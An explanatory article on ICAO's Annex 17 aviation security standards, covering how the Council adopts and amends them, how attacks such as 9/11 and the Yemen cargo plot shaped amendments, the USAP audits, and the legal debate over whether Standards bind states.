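# ICAO Annex 17 Security Standards and the Universal Security Audit Programme

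## ICAO and how it makes rules for civil aviation

Annex 17 is a set of rules that governments have agreed to follow to protect civil aircraft, airports and passengers from hijacking, sabotage and other attacks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency based in Montréal with 193 member countries, adopted it in 1974 and had amended it eighteen times by 2022. Since 2002, ICAO has also sent auditors to examine how well each member state oversees aviation security, under the Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP). Some researchers have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence, with common standards and audits of states.

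The system rests on a treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, which governments signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944 and which is usually called the Chicago Convention. Its first article recognises that each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so an airline needs a country's permission to run a scheduled service into it. But aircraft can cross borders safely only if radio procedures, runway markings and pilots' licences are much the same on both sides. In Article 37, the governments therefore promised to work towards the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules, and gave ICAO the job of writing international standards. Sovereignty and uniformity conflict, and many oddities of ICAO's system come from trying to achieve both.

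### The Assembly, the Council and the Secretariat

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the Assembly, which ICAO calls its sovereign body. The Assembly must meet at least once every three years. It elects the Council and approves the budget, and under the Chicago Convention it normally decides by a majority of the votes cast. With 193 member governments and possibly only one meeting every three years, the Assembly cannot practically draft technical rules, and the Convention leaves that work to the Council.

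The Council is a permanent body of member states elected by the Assembly, usually for three years. The Assembly must give adequate representation to the states most important in air transport, to those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and to every major region of the world. The Council adopts international standards and appoints ICAO's chief executive, the Secretary General. The Convention bars states' representatives on the Council from having a financial interest in an international airline.

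The Council has 40 members. Older descriptions give 36, which was correct until 12 June 2026, when ICAO announced that Ecuador had become the 128th state to ratify an amendment to the Convention that added four seats. The amendment needed 128 ratifications to enter into force. The Assembly elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new seats at an extraordinary session on 20 November, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists all 40 members, who will serve until the next election in 2028. No state holds a seat by right, and Russia is not currently on the Council.

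The Secretariat is ICAO's staff of international civil servants, headed by the Secretary General. The Convention forbids them to take instructions from any outside authority, and member states agree not to try to influence their own nationals on the staff. The Secretariat's Aviation Security Audit Section runs the security audits, which check whether states follow the rules made by the governments on the Council.

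### Annexes, Standards and Recommended Practices

Governments signed an amendment in October 2016 to add four seats to the Council, but it took almost ten years to come into force. Aviation could not work if every change to the rules on cockpit instruments or baggage checks required a treaty amendment, so the drafters of the 1944 Chicago Convention made the technical rules easier to change. The Council adopts these rules and, "for convenience", as the convention puts it, designates them as annexes to the treaty.

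An annex to the Convention is a set of rules on one subject, which the Council can change without amending the treaty itself. The 19 annexes and six sets of navigation procedures together contain over 12,000 provisions. According to ICAO, a provision usually takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption.

The ICAO Council did not adopt Annex 17, which covers security, until March 1974. It did so under Article 37, which lists the subjects on which ICAO is to write standards. The list includes airworthiness, meteorology, log books and customs procedures, but not protection against attack. ICAO's *Annex 17- Security* notes that the delegates at Chicago could hardly have foreseen hijackers and terrorists. However, Article 37 ends with a general clause covering other matters that concern the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation".

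For Annex 17, the proposals now come mainly from the Aviation Security Panel, an expert group. The text in force at the end of 2022, ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), is the twelfth edition. The Council adopted its newest provisions on 28 February 2022, and they became applicable on 18 November of that year. More changes are on the way: ECAC's *European Coordination Group discusses positions ahead of key ICAO security meetings* (2026) records European officials agreeing in February 2026 on their contribution to a letter about a nineteenth amendment. (ECAC is the European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental body.)

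Annexes contain two kinds of provision, Standards and Recommended Practices. A Standard is a specification whose uniform application ICAO considers *necessary* for the safety or regularity of international air navigation. States "will conform" to it, and a state that cannot must notify the Council. A Recommended Practice is a specification whose uniform application ICAO considers *desirable*, and states "will endeavour to conform" to it.

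ICAO prints Standards in ordinary type and writes them with "shall". It prints Recommended Practices in italics, under the label "Recommendation", and writes them with "should". For example, two provisions cover cooperation between governments. Each state *shall* set up procedures for sharing threat information, to the extent practicable, with other states whose security it affects. Each state *should* let other states see the appropriate parts of its national security programme if they ask. Only a failure to set up the procedures would breach a Standard.

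ICAO's *Auditing Annex 17 Standards* (2024), a set of slides for a seminar in Cairo, reports 95 Standards and 21 Recommended Practices in Annex 17. The Council has several times made a Recommended Practice a Standard when it amended the annex.

A Standard's legal force is less clear than the word "shall" suggests. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, new provisions take effect unless a majority of states registers disapproval, and each state must then either implement them or notify ICAO of a difference.

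### Safety and security

Aviation treats safety and security as separate fields, usually with separate specialists, although the words overlap in everyday English. Safety means preventing accidents, such as those caused by engine failure, a misread instrument or ice on the wing, while security means preventing attacks. ICAO defines aviation security as safeguarding civil aviation against "acts of unlawful interference", its term for hijacking, sabotage and similar acts, including attempts. The term also covers taking hostages at an airport, smuggling a weapon on board for a criminal purpose, using an airliner as a weapon, and giving a false bomb warning that puts a flight or people in a terminal at risk.

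An attacker may study an inspection schedule and wait for a gap in it, so security officials keep secret a good deal of information that safety officials would share. Annex 17 obliges states to protect sensitive security information, and ICAO restricts access to the *Aviation Security Manual*, its detailed guidance on implementing the annex. ICAO also audits safety and security separately. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which deals with accidents, is older than USAP, which deals with attacks.

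Annex 17 makes the "safety" of passengers, crew, ground staff and the public every state's primary objective, which can cause confusion. The word has its ordinary meaning of freedom from harm there, but the harm in question is still deliberate.

### Punishing attackers and preventing attacks

Governments met the hijackings of the 1960s and early 1970s with two sorts of law, and ICAO had a hand in both.

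One kind of treaty deals with offenders. The Tokyo Convention of 1963 settled which state has jurisdiction over crimes on board an aircraft, but it came into force only in December 1969, when hijackings were already rising fast. According to ICAO, 77 states met in The Hague in December 1970 over a convention on the unlawful seizure of aircraft, and a conference of 61 states in Montréal in September 1971 produced another on sabotage and other acts against the safety of civil aviation. The Hague and Montréal conventions require states to make these acts serious crimes. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the person or hand the case to its own prosecutors. This was meant to ensure that hijackers could not go free wherever they landed.

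Conventions such as those of The Hague and Montréal apply after somebody has attacked or tried to. Annex 17 obliges states to stop attacks from succeeding by searching passengers, guarding aircraft, checking the background of staff and controlling who gets near the runway. It also has a chapter on responding to an attack under way, but it lists no crimes and sets no penalties. A government joins the Hague or Montréal convention by separately ratifying it, whereas Annex 17 applies to every member of ICAO through the Chicago Convention.

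### From the Standard to the screener

Standard 4.4.1 of Annex 17 illustrates how ICAO's rules work. It requires each state to establish measures to ensure that passengers starting a journey on a commercial flight, and their cabin bags, are screened before they board. The standard places no direct obligation on airports, airlines or the staff who operate the X-ray machines, and several more steps are needed before it reaches them.

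The government first has to make the Standard binding on people inside its borders. States draw on ICAO's provisions when they write legally enforceable national regulations, and ICAO tries to word its provisions so that legislators can copy them with little change. Draft UK Government regulations, due to take effect on 25 January 2027, refer to the annex directly. They would give "acts of unlawful interference" in one section of the Aviation Security Act 1982 the same meaning as in the twelfth edition of Annex 17. Because the draft names the edition, a later change of wording by the Council would not alter British law on its own.

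Alongside its legislation, each state must have a written national civil aviation security programme, which sets out its regulations, practices and procedures for protecting aviation. Annex 17 requires the state to designate an "appropriate authority" within its administration to develop, implement and maintain the programme, and to tell ICAO which body it is. India's regulator for Annex 17 is the Bureau of Civil Aviation Security, which began in 1978 as a cell inside the civil aviation directorate and became an independent department in 1987.

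The state must give airports and airlines, in writing, the parts of the national programme that they need. It must require every airport serving civil aviation to have its own written security programme that meets the national one, and ensure that its commercial airlines have one too. When an airline flies abroad, the country it flies to must also require it to keep written procedures that satisfy that country's programme.

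The state must ensure that screeners are certified under the national programme, which means that the appropriate authority, or someone acting for it, has formally evaluated their competence. Screeners must also pass a background check before they start work. The appropriate authority must then check whether security measures work through audits, inspections and tests, and the people who do the checking must be independent of those who carry out the measures. A test may be covert, with an inspector simulating an attempted attack.

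ICAO leaves some details to the state at almost every step. The Standards on passenger screening do not specify a scanner model or a detection rate. States must use "appropriate" methods capable of detecting explosives and, if they do not use those methods continuously, must use them unpredictably. The appropriate authority decides how competent a screener must be. Even the restricted manual is guidance, and ICAO tells states that other ways of meeting the provisions may be equally appropriate. As a result, two countries can both comply with Standard 4.4.1 and run checkpoints that look quite different.

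ICAO deals with governments and does not license airports, certify screeners or approve airlines' security programmes. On its website, ICAO calls interpreting and implementing its standards, including those on security, a "sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities", and it directs people with a complaint about an airport or airline to the civil aviation authority of the country concerned. Its auditors visit airports to check whether the state's oversight works. If they find screeners letting bags through unexamined, they report it as a deficiency of the state.

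The main dates in the history of the system are these:

- **1944:** Governments sign the Chicago Convention.
- **1974:** The ICAO Council adopts Annex 17.
- **2001:** The Council amends Annex 17 after the attacks of 11 September.
- **2002:** ICAO begins its security audits under USAP.
- **2008:** ICAO begins a second cycle of security audits.
- **2015:** USAP moves to its present form, the continuous monitoring approach.

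## What Annex 17 requires and how attacks changed it

The ICAO Assembly first called for action on hijacking in Buenos Aires in 1968, but ICAO took more than five years to produce a set of security rules. After the Assembly's call, the Council asked two existing bodies, one for air transport and one for air navigation, to study how to protect airports and aircraft. On 10 April 1969 it added a Committee on Unlawful Interference. Hijackings kept rising, and from 16 to 30 June 1970 governments met in Montréal for an extraordinary Assembly on security alone.

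That Assembly attached security specifications to one of its resolutions and asked the Council to turn them into Standards, Recommended Practices or guidance. ICAO published the guidance first, as a security manual, in November 1971. According to ICAO's *Annex 17*, a short history, governments received draft standards for comment in December 1972, and the Council adopted the annex on 22 March 1974. The rules became applicable on 27 February 1975.

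### What the current text requires

The rules in ICAO's *Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, Aviation Security* (2022) fill only 16 pages. Their chapters cover definitions, general principles, organisation, prevention and response. A longer attachment reprints security provisions from other annexes, including a requirement that larger airliners have a cockpit door able to resist small-arms fire and grenade shrapnel.

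The organisation chapter requires each state to have a national programme and an appropriate authority, to keep the threat to aviation in its territory under constant review, and to adjust its programme as the threat changes. Each state must also have a national committee or similar body to coordinate government departments, airports, airlines and air traffic services, and each airport must have its own security committee. Airport designers must build security needs into new terminals. The rules are looser for private flying, where a written security programme for operators of aircraft over 5,700 kg is only a Recommended Practice.

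Everyone allowed unescorted on the airside, the controlled part of an airport around the runways and aircraft, needs security awareness training. Under the annex, states *should* also require airports, airlines and others to promote security culture, by which ICAO means the norms, values and attitudes that show in how an organisation's staff behave every day.

Standard 3.5.1, on quality control, is one of the most demanding. A state must give its inspectors the authority to obtain any relevant information and enforce corrections. It must run a confidential reporting system for passengers, crew and ground staff. It must also record its inspectors' findings, look for causes and patterns in the failures, and verify that the remedies have lasted.

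The chapter on prevention starts with access control. Under Standard 4.2.3, a state must have an identification system for people and vehicles, let only those with a legitimate reason onto the airside, and check their identity and authorisation at designated checkpoints. Staff entering the most sensitive areas must go through screening, as passengers do.

Standard 4.4.4 requires states to protect screened passengers and their cabin bags from interference until they board. If these passengers mix with unscreened people, security staff must screen the passengers again, so one unguarded door can force an airport to empty part of a terminal. Passengers changing planes normally need screening again too, but a state may waive this if it has validated the checks at the first airport and the passengers have stayed protected since. Aviation officials call this one-stop security.

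Under Standard 4.5.4, states must ensure that airlines do not carry the hold baggage of a passenger who checks in but does not board, unless the airline has identified the baggage as unaccompanied and it has gone through appropriate screening. Airlines therefore need to know, for every flight, which bags belong to people on board.

Cargo differs in that much of the checking can happen before it reaches the airport. A state may approve freight forwarders as "regulated agents", and shippers of their own goods as "known consignors", to apply security controls. Each consignment then travels with a record of its security status. Standard 4.6.5 requires screening for cargo whose security no approved body can confirm.

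The provisions on landside areas (the public parts of an airport) and cyber threats are much more general. States must identify landside areas, set security measures there according to risk, and name who is responsible. They must also ensure that aviation organisations identify and protect their critical computer systems. The annex mentions specific techniques, such as separating networks and limiting remote access, only in a Recommended Practice.

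If a hijacked aircraft lands on a state's territory, Standard 5.2.4 in the response chapter requires the state to keep it on the ground as far as practicable, unless letting it leave is necessary to protect human life. After any attack, the state must send ICAO the relevant security information, and its appropriate authority must re-evaluate security controls and remedy the weaknesses.

### How an amendment is made

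Most changes to Annex 17 now begin in the Aviation Security Panel. The Panel has its origins in a crisis in 1985, when the Council wanted urgent changes and appointed an ad hoc group of experts. By the next amendment, in 1989, the Panel was doing that work. Governments nominate its members, who are specialists. In 2019 they included experts from eight EU countries, according to a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

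The Panel's proposals go to the Council, and ICAO sends them to all member states for comment in a letter marked confidential. The Council's own security committee, the 1969 committee under a new name, also considers them. *Conclusion of the 238th ICAO Council Session* (Italian Delegation to ICAO, 2026) reports that Italy will chair the committee for the first time in the coming year. Adoption then requires two-thirds of the Council, now 27 votes.

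An amendment has three dates. The Council *adopts* it on the first. States then have at least three months to register disapproval, and unless a majority do so, the amendment becomes *effective* on the second. It becomes *applicable* on the third, when states are supposed to be following it.

Amendment 18 shows the ordinary pace of amendment. The Panel finished its meeting on 4 June 2021. ICAO's *Global Aviation Security Plan, security Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* records that the letter to states went out on 20 July and asked for replies by 20 October. By mid-December, 123 member states had answered, a little under two-thirds. The Council adopted the amendment on 28 February 2022. It became effective on 18 July and applicable on 18 November, more than 17 months after the Panel's meeting.

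### Amendments and the attacks before them

The annex's foreword lists every amendment with its subjects, its dates and the bodies that proposed it, but does not name any attack. The table below lists some of the main amendments beside well-known attacks and plots that came before them.

| Amendment | Adopted | Earlier attack or plot | Main changes | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | December 1985 | Bombing of Air India Flight 182, June 1985 | 11 new provisions; 19 provisions adopted as Standards | Timing, and the Council's demand for urgency |
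| 7 | June 1989 | Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, December 1988 | Chapters reorganised; provisions added for "new situations" | ICAO cites "grave acts" since 1985 |
| 10 | December 2001 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Domestic flights, cockpit protection, threat information and much else | Documented |
| 12 | November 2010 | Bombs in air cargo from Yemen, October 2010 | Air traffic services, cargo supply chain, cyber threats | Timing only |
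| 13 | November 2012 | The same cargo plot | Rules for high-risk cargo; common baseline for all cargo | Timing and subject |
| 15 | November 2016 | Attacks in public areas of Brussels and Istanbul airports, March and June 2016 | Landside security, portable missiles, behaviour detection | Timing and subject |
| 18 | February 2022 | No single attack | Security culture, explosives in hold baggage, quality control | ICAO cites the general level of threat |

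The wording for Amendment 7 almost names Lockerbie, where a suitcase bomb in the hold destroyed the aircraft six months before the Council adopted the amendment. But the foreword first mentions comprehensive screening of checked baggage under Amendment 8, adopted in September 1992 and applicable from April 1993. If that screening requirement was a response to Lockerbie, it took more than four years to come into effect.

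### Amendment 10

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the only ones that ICAO's own records clearly link to changes in Annex 17. In *Honouring the victims of 9/11* (2026), ICAO Council President Toshiyuki Onuma and Secretary General Juan Carlos Salazar recall that 169 countries met in Montréal within two weeks and unanimously condemned the use of aircraft as weapons. The Annex's foreword lists that Assembly's first resolution, A33-1, as the basis for Amendment 10, and ICAO says the Council "rapidly approved" the changes in response to the attacks.

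The four hijacked aircraft were on domestic American flights, but Annex 17 was written for international aviation, so Amendment 10 added a provision on domestic flights. In the current wording, each state must ensure that security measures apply to domestic operations "to the extent practicable", based on its own risk assessment. ICAO considers Annex 17 unique among the annexes because of this provision. The qualification gives governments wide discretion, however, and a state that judges the risk on its domestic routes to be low can do less there.

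Amendment 10 made other changes that fit what had happened, introducing provisions on protecting the cockpit, on armed officers aboard aircraft, and on sharing threat information between governments. A ministerial conference in early 2002 also urged states to keep cockpit doors closed and share threat information, and directed ICAO to amend the relevant annexes as a high priority, according to a paper for an ICAO regional meeting. Annex 17 now requires states to make their airlines keep unauthorised people out of the cockpit during flight.

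Much of Amendment 10 had less to do with how the hijackers operated. It covered hold baggage, national quality control, airport access, national security committees, and flights that one airline sells and another operates. It also turned several Recommended Practices into Standards. The Panel is unlikely to have thought of all this in the autumn of 2001. The attacks probably gave governments a reason to agree quickly to changes that specialists already wanted, although the foreword does not indicate how old the proposals were.

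The Council adopted Amendment 10 on 7 December 2001, 87 days after the attacks. For Amendment 18, the government comment period alone lasted 92 days. The later stages of Amendment 10 were less hurried. It became effective on 15 April 2002 and applicable on 1 July, nearly seven months after adoption. The same interval was nearly nine months for Amendment 18 and about five months for Amendments 6 and 7. The Council agreed on a text exceptionally fast in 2001, but the new rules did not apply until more than nine months after the attacks.

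### Amendments 12 and 13

The adoption date of Amendment 12 can be misleading. On 29 October 2010, officials in Britain and Dubai intercepted two bombs hidden in printers sent from Yemen as air cargo. The Council adopted the amendment, which included new provisions on cargo, 19 days later. Air Cargo News' *ICAO says blowing up aircraft illegal* presented the stricter standards as coming in the wake of the bomb threat.

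The same article quotes the Council's President, Roberto Kobeh González, as saying that the revision "has been in development for some time". He must be right, since 19 days is too short for ICAO to have drafted the amendment and consulted governments on it. The plot may have made governments more willing to vote for the amendment, but it cannot be the reason ICAO drafted it.

Amendment 13, two years later, is the likelier response to the Yemen plot. It introduced a definition of high-risk cargo and set common minimum measures for cargo on passenger and all-cargo aircraft. In the current text, cargo is high-risk if specific intelligence indicates that it poses a threat, or if it shows anomalies or signs of tampering. ICAO attributes the amendment to the committee, the Panel and a high-level security conference in 2012, and does not mention the plot.

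Amendment 12 also extended Annex 17 to air traffic service providers, the organisations whose controllers direct aircraft. Under what is now Standard 3.6, each state must require them to have security provisions that meet its national programme. Someone who disabled a control centre could disrupt hundreds of flights.

### Amendment 18 and after

By the time of Amendment 18, attacks were influencing the annex less directly. The amendment's provision on security culture followed a year-long ICAO campaign on the subject in 2021, which Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council adopts updated aviation security standards* cites in explaining the change. The rest of the amendment consisted of three new Standards on airlines' security programmes, the detection of explosives in hold baggage, and the essential elements of national quality control. ICAO (2022) said the changes were meant to keep the annex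 in proportion to the level of threat.

Amendments 17 and 18 may have been influenced by an older attack, the bombing that destroyed a Russian airliner over Sinai in October 2015 and killed 224 people. Less than a year later, in 2016, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2309. In 2023 Salazar told a committee of the Council that two amendments had helped to implement the resolution by improving the detection of explosives, dealing better with insider threats and promoting security culture. Those subjects match Amendments 17 and 18. Any influence of the bombing on Annex 17 would have come through the Security Council and taken between four and seven years to appear.

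The Council amended the annex again at the session that ended on 26 June 2026, adopting several changes that the Italian Delegation to ICAO described as strengthening security while making connections between states easier. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) describes Amendment 19, the proposal before that session. The amendment would define transfer and transit passengers in the same way as ICAO's manual and extend a Recommended Practice on human factors, which covered only new equipment, to policies and procedures.

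None of the changes in the proposal was a response to an attack. The most practical one concerned Standard 4.3.1, which requires staff to check or search an aircraft before it begins a commercial journey. The existing wording made no exception for one-stop security, although the Standards on transfer passengers and their bags did. The amendment would let states waive the check where a robust one-stop arrangement exists. The Commission wanted this partly because ICAO's auditors could otherwise record a deficiency against European states whose arrangements worked well.

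### Whether the annex only reacts to the last attack

Annex 17 has changed both in response to attacks and for unrelated reasons. Amendments 6, 7 and 10 give some support to the familiar complaint that aviation security rules are always a response to the previous attack. However, the Council adopted Amendment 11 in 2005 largely to clarify existing wording, so that states would interpret it in the same way and auditors could check it more easily.

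The cyber provisions are the best counterexample, because the Council adopted them without waiting for a disaster in aviation. They first appear in the amendment table in November 2010, when nobody was known to have brought down an airliner by hacking. The Council returned to the subject in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and the basic duty to protect critical systems is now a Standard. The Council did not need extraordinary foresight, because criminals and governments were already attacking computers in other industries.

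The rule on air traffic services is a weaker case. In March 1978 protesters broke into the control tower of Tokyo's new Narita airport and smashed its equipment, which delayed the opening by weeks. But that was 32 years before the amendment, so it can hardly count as the "last attack" to which the Council was reacting.

In other cases, the amendment table shows no response until more than a decade after an attack. Gunmen attacked passengers at check-in counters in Rome and Vienna on 27 December 1985, eight days after the Council had adopted Amendment 6. Landside security does not appear in the table until 2014, and then only as a Recommended Practice. Attackers fired portable missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa in November 2002, but such weapons first appear in the table in 2016.

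Onuma and Salazar rank terrorist use of drones first among the new threats to aviation, and ICAO has published guidance on protecting airports from them. But neither the twelfth edition's Standards nor the changes proposed for Amendment 19 mention drones by name. A state could treat drones as covered by Standard 4.3.6, which applies to portable missiles and "other weapons representing a similar threat" near an airport, but that depends on its own risk assessment.

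## In what sense the standards are binding

How much a state must do about drones, or any other threat, depends on the wording of Annex 17 and the legal force of a Standard. A state can meet its obligations either by complying with a Standard or by notifying ICAO of a difference. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether such a rule counts as law.

### The four articles

The arrangement rests on four articles of the Chicago Convention. Under Article 37, as reproduced by PacLII (an online law library for the Pacific islands), each state "undertakes to collaborate" in securing uniformity. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice read "undertakes" as a formal promise that creates an obligation. But states promised only to collaborate as far as practicable, which is less than promising to comply with every rule ICAO writes.

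Article 54(l) requires the Council to adopt standards and notify every state. In the doctoral thesis *Aviation Safety and ICAO*, Huang (2009), a lawyer who worked at ICAO, takes the article's phrase "for convenience" as a sign that the drafters did not intend the annexes to be an integral part of the treaty.

Article 90 requires a two-thirds majority in the Council to adopt a Standard, which now means 27 governments. Once the Council has adopted it, 97 of the 193 member states would have to register disapproval to stop it, so governments that do not reply count, in effect, as votes in favour. If the objectors are in the minority, the Standard takes effect for them too, and any that want to stay outside it must write to ICAO again under Article 38.

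Article 38 allows a state to depart from a Standard on three grounds. The state may find it impracticable to comply in all respects, find it impracticable to bring its own rules into full accord with a Standard that the Council has amended, or deem it "necessary" to adopt rules that differ in any particular respect. Even a state that could comply may use the third ground. The state does not need permission from ICAO or any other government, but it must notify ICAO immediately, and the Council must then immediately notify all the other states.

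The definition of a Standard in the foreword to Annex 17 suggests a narrower right, because it makes notification compulsory "in the event of impossibility of compliance". Impossibility is a much stricter test than impracticability or necessity, the grounds in Article 38. But ICAO cannot use a definition to take away a right that the treaty gives to states, so the wording of Article 38 should prevail.

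When the Council amends a Standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days from adoption to notify the Council of the difference or indicate what it proposes to do. This deadline falls before the amendment takes effect; for Amendment 18, it would have been 29 April 2022, nearly three months before the effective date.

### Acceptance by silence

Unlike a change to an Annex, an amendment to the treaty itself binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that does nothing stays outside. Under Article 94, two-thirds of the Assembly must approve the amendment, and at least two-thirds of all member states must ratify it before it comes into force. These requirements explain the wait of almost ten years for the larger Council. Amendment 18 to Annex 17, by contrast, became effective less than five months after its adoption. If states had to ratify each change to Annex 17,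 some might still be applying the 1974 text while their neighbours applied later ones.

The drawback of this speed is that most governments can comment on drafts but cannot vote on the final text, because 153 member states have no seat on the Council. Huang warns that a few states could control rulemaking. Few experts from developing countries reach ICAO's technical panels, and those who do often lack the money and technical support that their colleagues from richer states have. Once a panel has finished a package, the bodies above it find it hard to start again.

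Governments probably tolerate acceptance by silence because Article 38 lets each of them opt out of a rule. Edward Warner, who presented the relevant committee's report at the Chicago conference in 1944, said that the Council was to have a free hand in writing and amending annexes and that, as a "necessary consequence of that flexibility", the annexes would have "no compulsory force". The drafters were tougher on treaty amendments. Article 94 allows the Assembly to decide that a state will lose its ICAO membership if it fails to ratify a particular amendment in time. The Convention contains no such threat for a state that declines a Standard.

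### The argument that Annex 17 is binding

In spite of Warner's statement, there is a good argument that the Standards bind states:

1. In Article 37, states promised to work towards uniform rules and gave ICAO the job of writing them.
2. The Council adopted the Standards of Annex 17 under Article 90, and they have come into force.
3. Except in war or a national emergency, a state may lawfully decline a Standard only by notifying a difference.
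4. A state that has not notified a difference must therefore comply.

Huang defends essentially this argument, and reads Warner as meaning only that states keep their freedom to notify differences. Part of the case rests on Article 90, which refers to annexes "coming into force", which suggests that they are law. This evidence is weak because the phrase covers whole annexes, including their Recommended Practices, which Huang agrees are not binding. Thomas Buergenthal, whose 1969 book on ICAO's law-making is a standard work, attributed the confusion to hasty drafting at Chicago.

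Article 38 gives the argument better support, because a duty to declare every departure from a rule suggests that states were supposed to follow it. But the duty could exist only to inform pilots and airlines, who need to know how practices differ between countries whether or not anybody is breaking the law. Article 84 is stronger evidence. It empowers the Council to decide disagreements between states over the interpretation or application of the Convention "and its Annexes", so the drafters evidently expected one state to be able to hold another to an annex.

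Buergenthal thought the obligation was much weaker. According to Huang, he held that, with certain exceptions, states need not comply with an annex unless they find it practicable. They must judge this in good faith, but a government can always find a practical reason for doing something else. Huang replies that states have less freedom than they used to. In 2007 the Assembly added a sentence to one of its resolutions asking any state unable to comply to give ICAO its reasons, and it is harder for a government to be the sole judge of what is practicable once it has let auditors in. The change is modest, because the resolution uses the word "should" and ICAO cannot overrule a government whose reason is poor.

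Buergenthal was right that states can easily opt out of a Standard by notification, but a state that has not done so may still have a duty to comply. Similarly, a tenant who can end a lease by giving notice owes rent until the lease ends.

A standard can bind a government even though ICAO cannot fine it for noncompliance. Few treaties provide for fines, and states generally accept that treaties bind them all the same. Under Article 54(j), the Council must report infractions to other states, which may respond with pressure of their own.

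State practice raises the most awkward objection. For decades, relatively few states told ICAO whether they could comply with its standards, and many failed to notify differences. Some developing countries lacked the experts to understand the annexes fully, let alone compare them with their own rules. Michael Milde, a former director of ICAO's Legal Bureau, compared the implementation of the standards to the emperor's new clothes, which everybody praised although the emperor was naked. When ICAO began auditing aviation safety, even the most developed aviation states discovered differences that they had not notified.

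Widespread disobedience does not seem to show that there was never an obligation. Assad Kotaite, then President of the ICAO Council, argued in 1995 that the founders had built a "watertight system" in which states either comply or file differences, with no third possibility. This is a convincing reading of the treaty. A government that does not know its rules differ from ICAO's is not claiming a right to keep quiet about them. In practice, however, some states neither comply nor file differences, so when a state has notified no difference, other governments cannot safely infer that it complies.

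### Quasi-legislation and soft law

Kerr (2020) calls ICAO a "powerful quasi-legislative organization", and ICAO itself describes adopting standards and recommended practices as its most important "legislative function". ICAO resembles a legislature in that a body of 40 governments makes general rules that take effect for all 193 members, including those that voted against them or had no vote. It is only "quasi-legislative" because a member can exempt itself from a rule by letter, whereas citizens cannot exempt themselves from a statute that way.

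The jurist Hanna Saba went further in 1964 and argued that a regulation adopted under a treaty becomes an international agreement in its own right. A notified difference would then be a reservation, which lets a state join a treaty without accepting all of it. Differences don't match reservations well, because a state normally makes reservations when it joins a treaty but can notify a difference years after a Standard has come into force.

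Other writers put ICAO's standards closer to "soft law", meaning norms that influence how states behave without creating a legal duty. On this view, the standards are effective because of procedures such as notification and audits. The term describes Recommended Practices and ICAO's manuals well, since many states follow them out of respect for the expertise behind them. It is also consistent with Warner's denial of compulsory force.

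A state that neither complies with a Standard nor notifies ICAO of the difference has broken the treaty, whether or not the Standards are soft law. Milde considered the commitment in Article 37 weak, but he called the duty to notify differences an unconditional legal obligation, and on the plain words of Article 38 he was right. If the Standards are soft law, the state's only breach is the failure to notify. If Huang is right, the state has also broken the Standard itself, for example by failing to screen baggage, and remains in breach until it screens the bags or notifies the difference.

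The distinction would matter most after an attack. Suppose a bomb in an unscreened suitcase destroys an airliner, and the state where the suitcase was loaded notifies ICAO of a difference a week later. The notification could change the state's future obligations on either view, but only Huang's view would allow another government to argue that the state had a duty to screen the suitcase.

Huang has the stronger argument, mainly because of Articles 38 and 84. The Standards are binding in the sense that a state must either comply with a Standard or declare that it does not, but ICAO cannot hold a government to a Standard against its will.

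### States that notify a difference

A state that notifies a difference is using the Convention as its drafters intended. The United States did so over Annex 18, which covers dangerous goods. In 1981 the Council was considering a Standard that would oblige states to follow a long and frequently revised set of ICAO technical instructions. American law required the government to issue its own regulations, so the American representative could not guarantee compliance with every detail and proposed a Recommended Practice instead. The Council adopted the Standard anyway, and the United States notified a difference. In January 2007 the United States was still the only country to have notified one to that provision.

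Huang doubts that states are free to depart from every Standard by notifying a difference. Annex 17, for example, requires states to prevent unauthorised weapons and explosives from getting on board aircraft. Huang argues that no government could notify a difference from this rule and then let passengers carry bombs to another country. Other states would probably ban its flights, and the rule may by now bind states even if they notify a difference.

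Huang is surely right about the ban. It would show that other governments could protect themselves, but it would not show that the state had lost its right under Article 38, which covers "any" international standard. Such a stark case is also unlikely, because Standard 4.1.1 applies only to items whose carriage "is not authorized". A government that wants to allow armed officers on board can authorise their weapons and still comply.

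### Standards that bend

Some Standards contain their own exceptions. The best example is the rule on domestic flights, which is qualified by the phrase "to the extent practicable", a compromise over ICAO's powers. According to Huang, when the Council debated the draft in December 2001, Australia's representative was unsure that ICAO had the authority to impose such a Standard, and Britain's thought ICAO was beginning to exceed its legal limits. Nigeria's representative found it ironic to qualify the rule when the attacks of 11 September had involved domestic aviation. Others called the wording the best compromise available. The Council adopted the rule unanimously, including the votes of those who had questioned its legality.

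Because of the qualification, a state that finds it impracticable to screen passengers on small domestic flights can argue that it already complies and so has no difference to notify under Article 38. Other governments then learn less than they would if the Standard were stricter and the state notified a difference from it.

But "shall" still imposes some obligation in such a rule. The 2001 text required states to apply only the principles behind security measures to domestic flights. The current text refers to the measures themselves and requires states to base their decisions on a risk assessment by the national authorities. So a government that has never assessed the risk to its domestic flights cannot claim to meet the Standard, even if its arrangements are sensible.

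A state may also meet the wording of a Standard with a weak measure. Standard 4.5.2 requires states to screen hold baggage by appropriate methods capable of detecting explosives, but the national authority defines the standards for that screening. A government could buy a scanner that detects explosives in a laboratory, set a low pass mark for the people operating it, and claim compliance. Standard 4.6.1 requires "appropriate security controls" for cargo, with screening only "where practicable".

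Other parts of Annex 17 weaken that claim. Standard 2.1.3 requires a state's regulations and procedures to protect passengers, crew and the public, and Standard 3.5.1 requires the state to validate the effectiveness of its national programme. If inspectors repeatedly got test bombs past the scanner and the government did nothing, it would probably be in breach of 3.5.1 even if the scanner met the wording of 4.5.2. A government that never ran a realistic test would also be in breach, but that would be harder for outsiders to prove.

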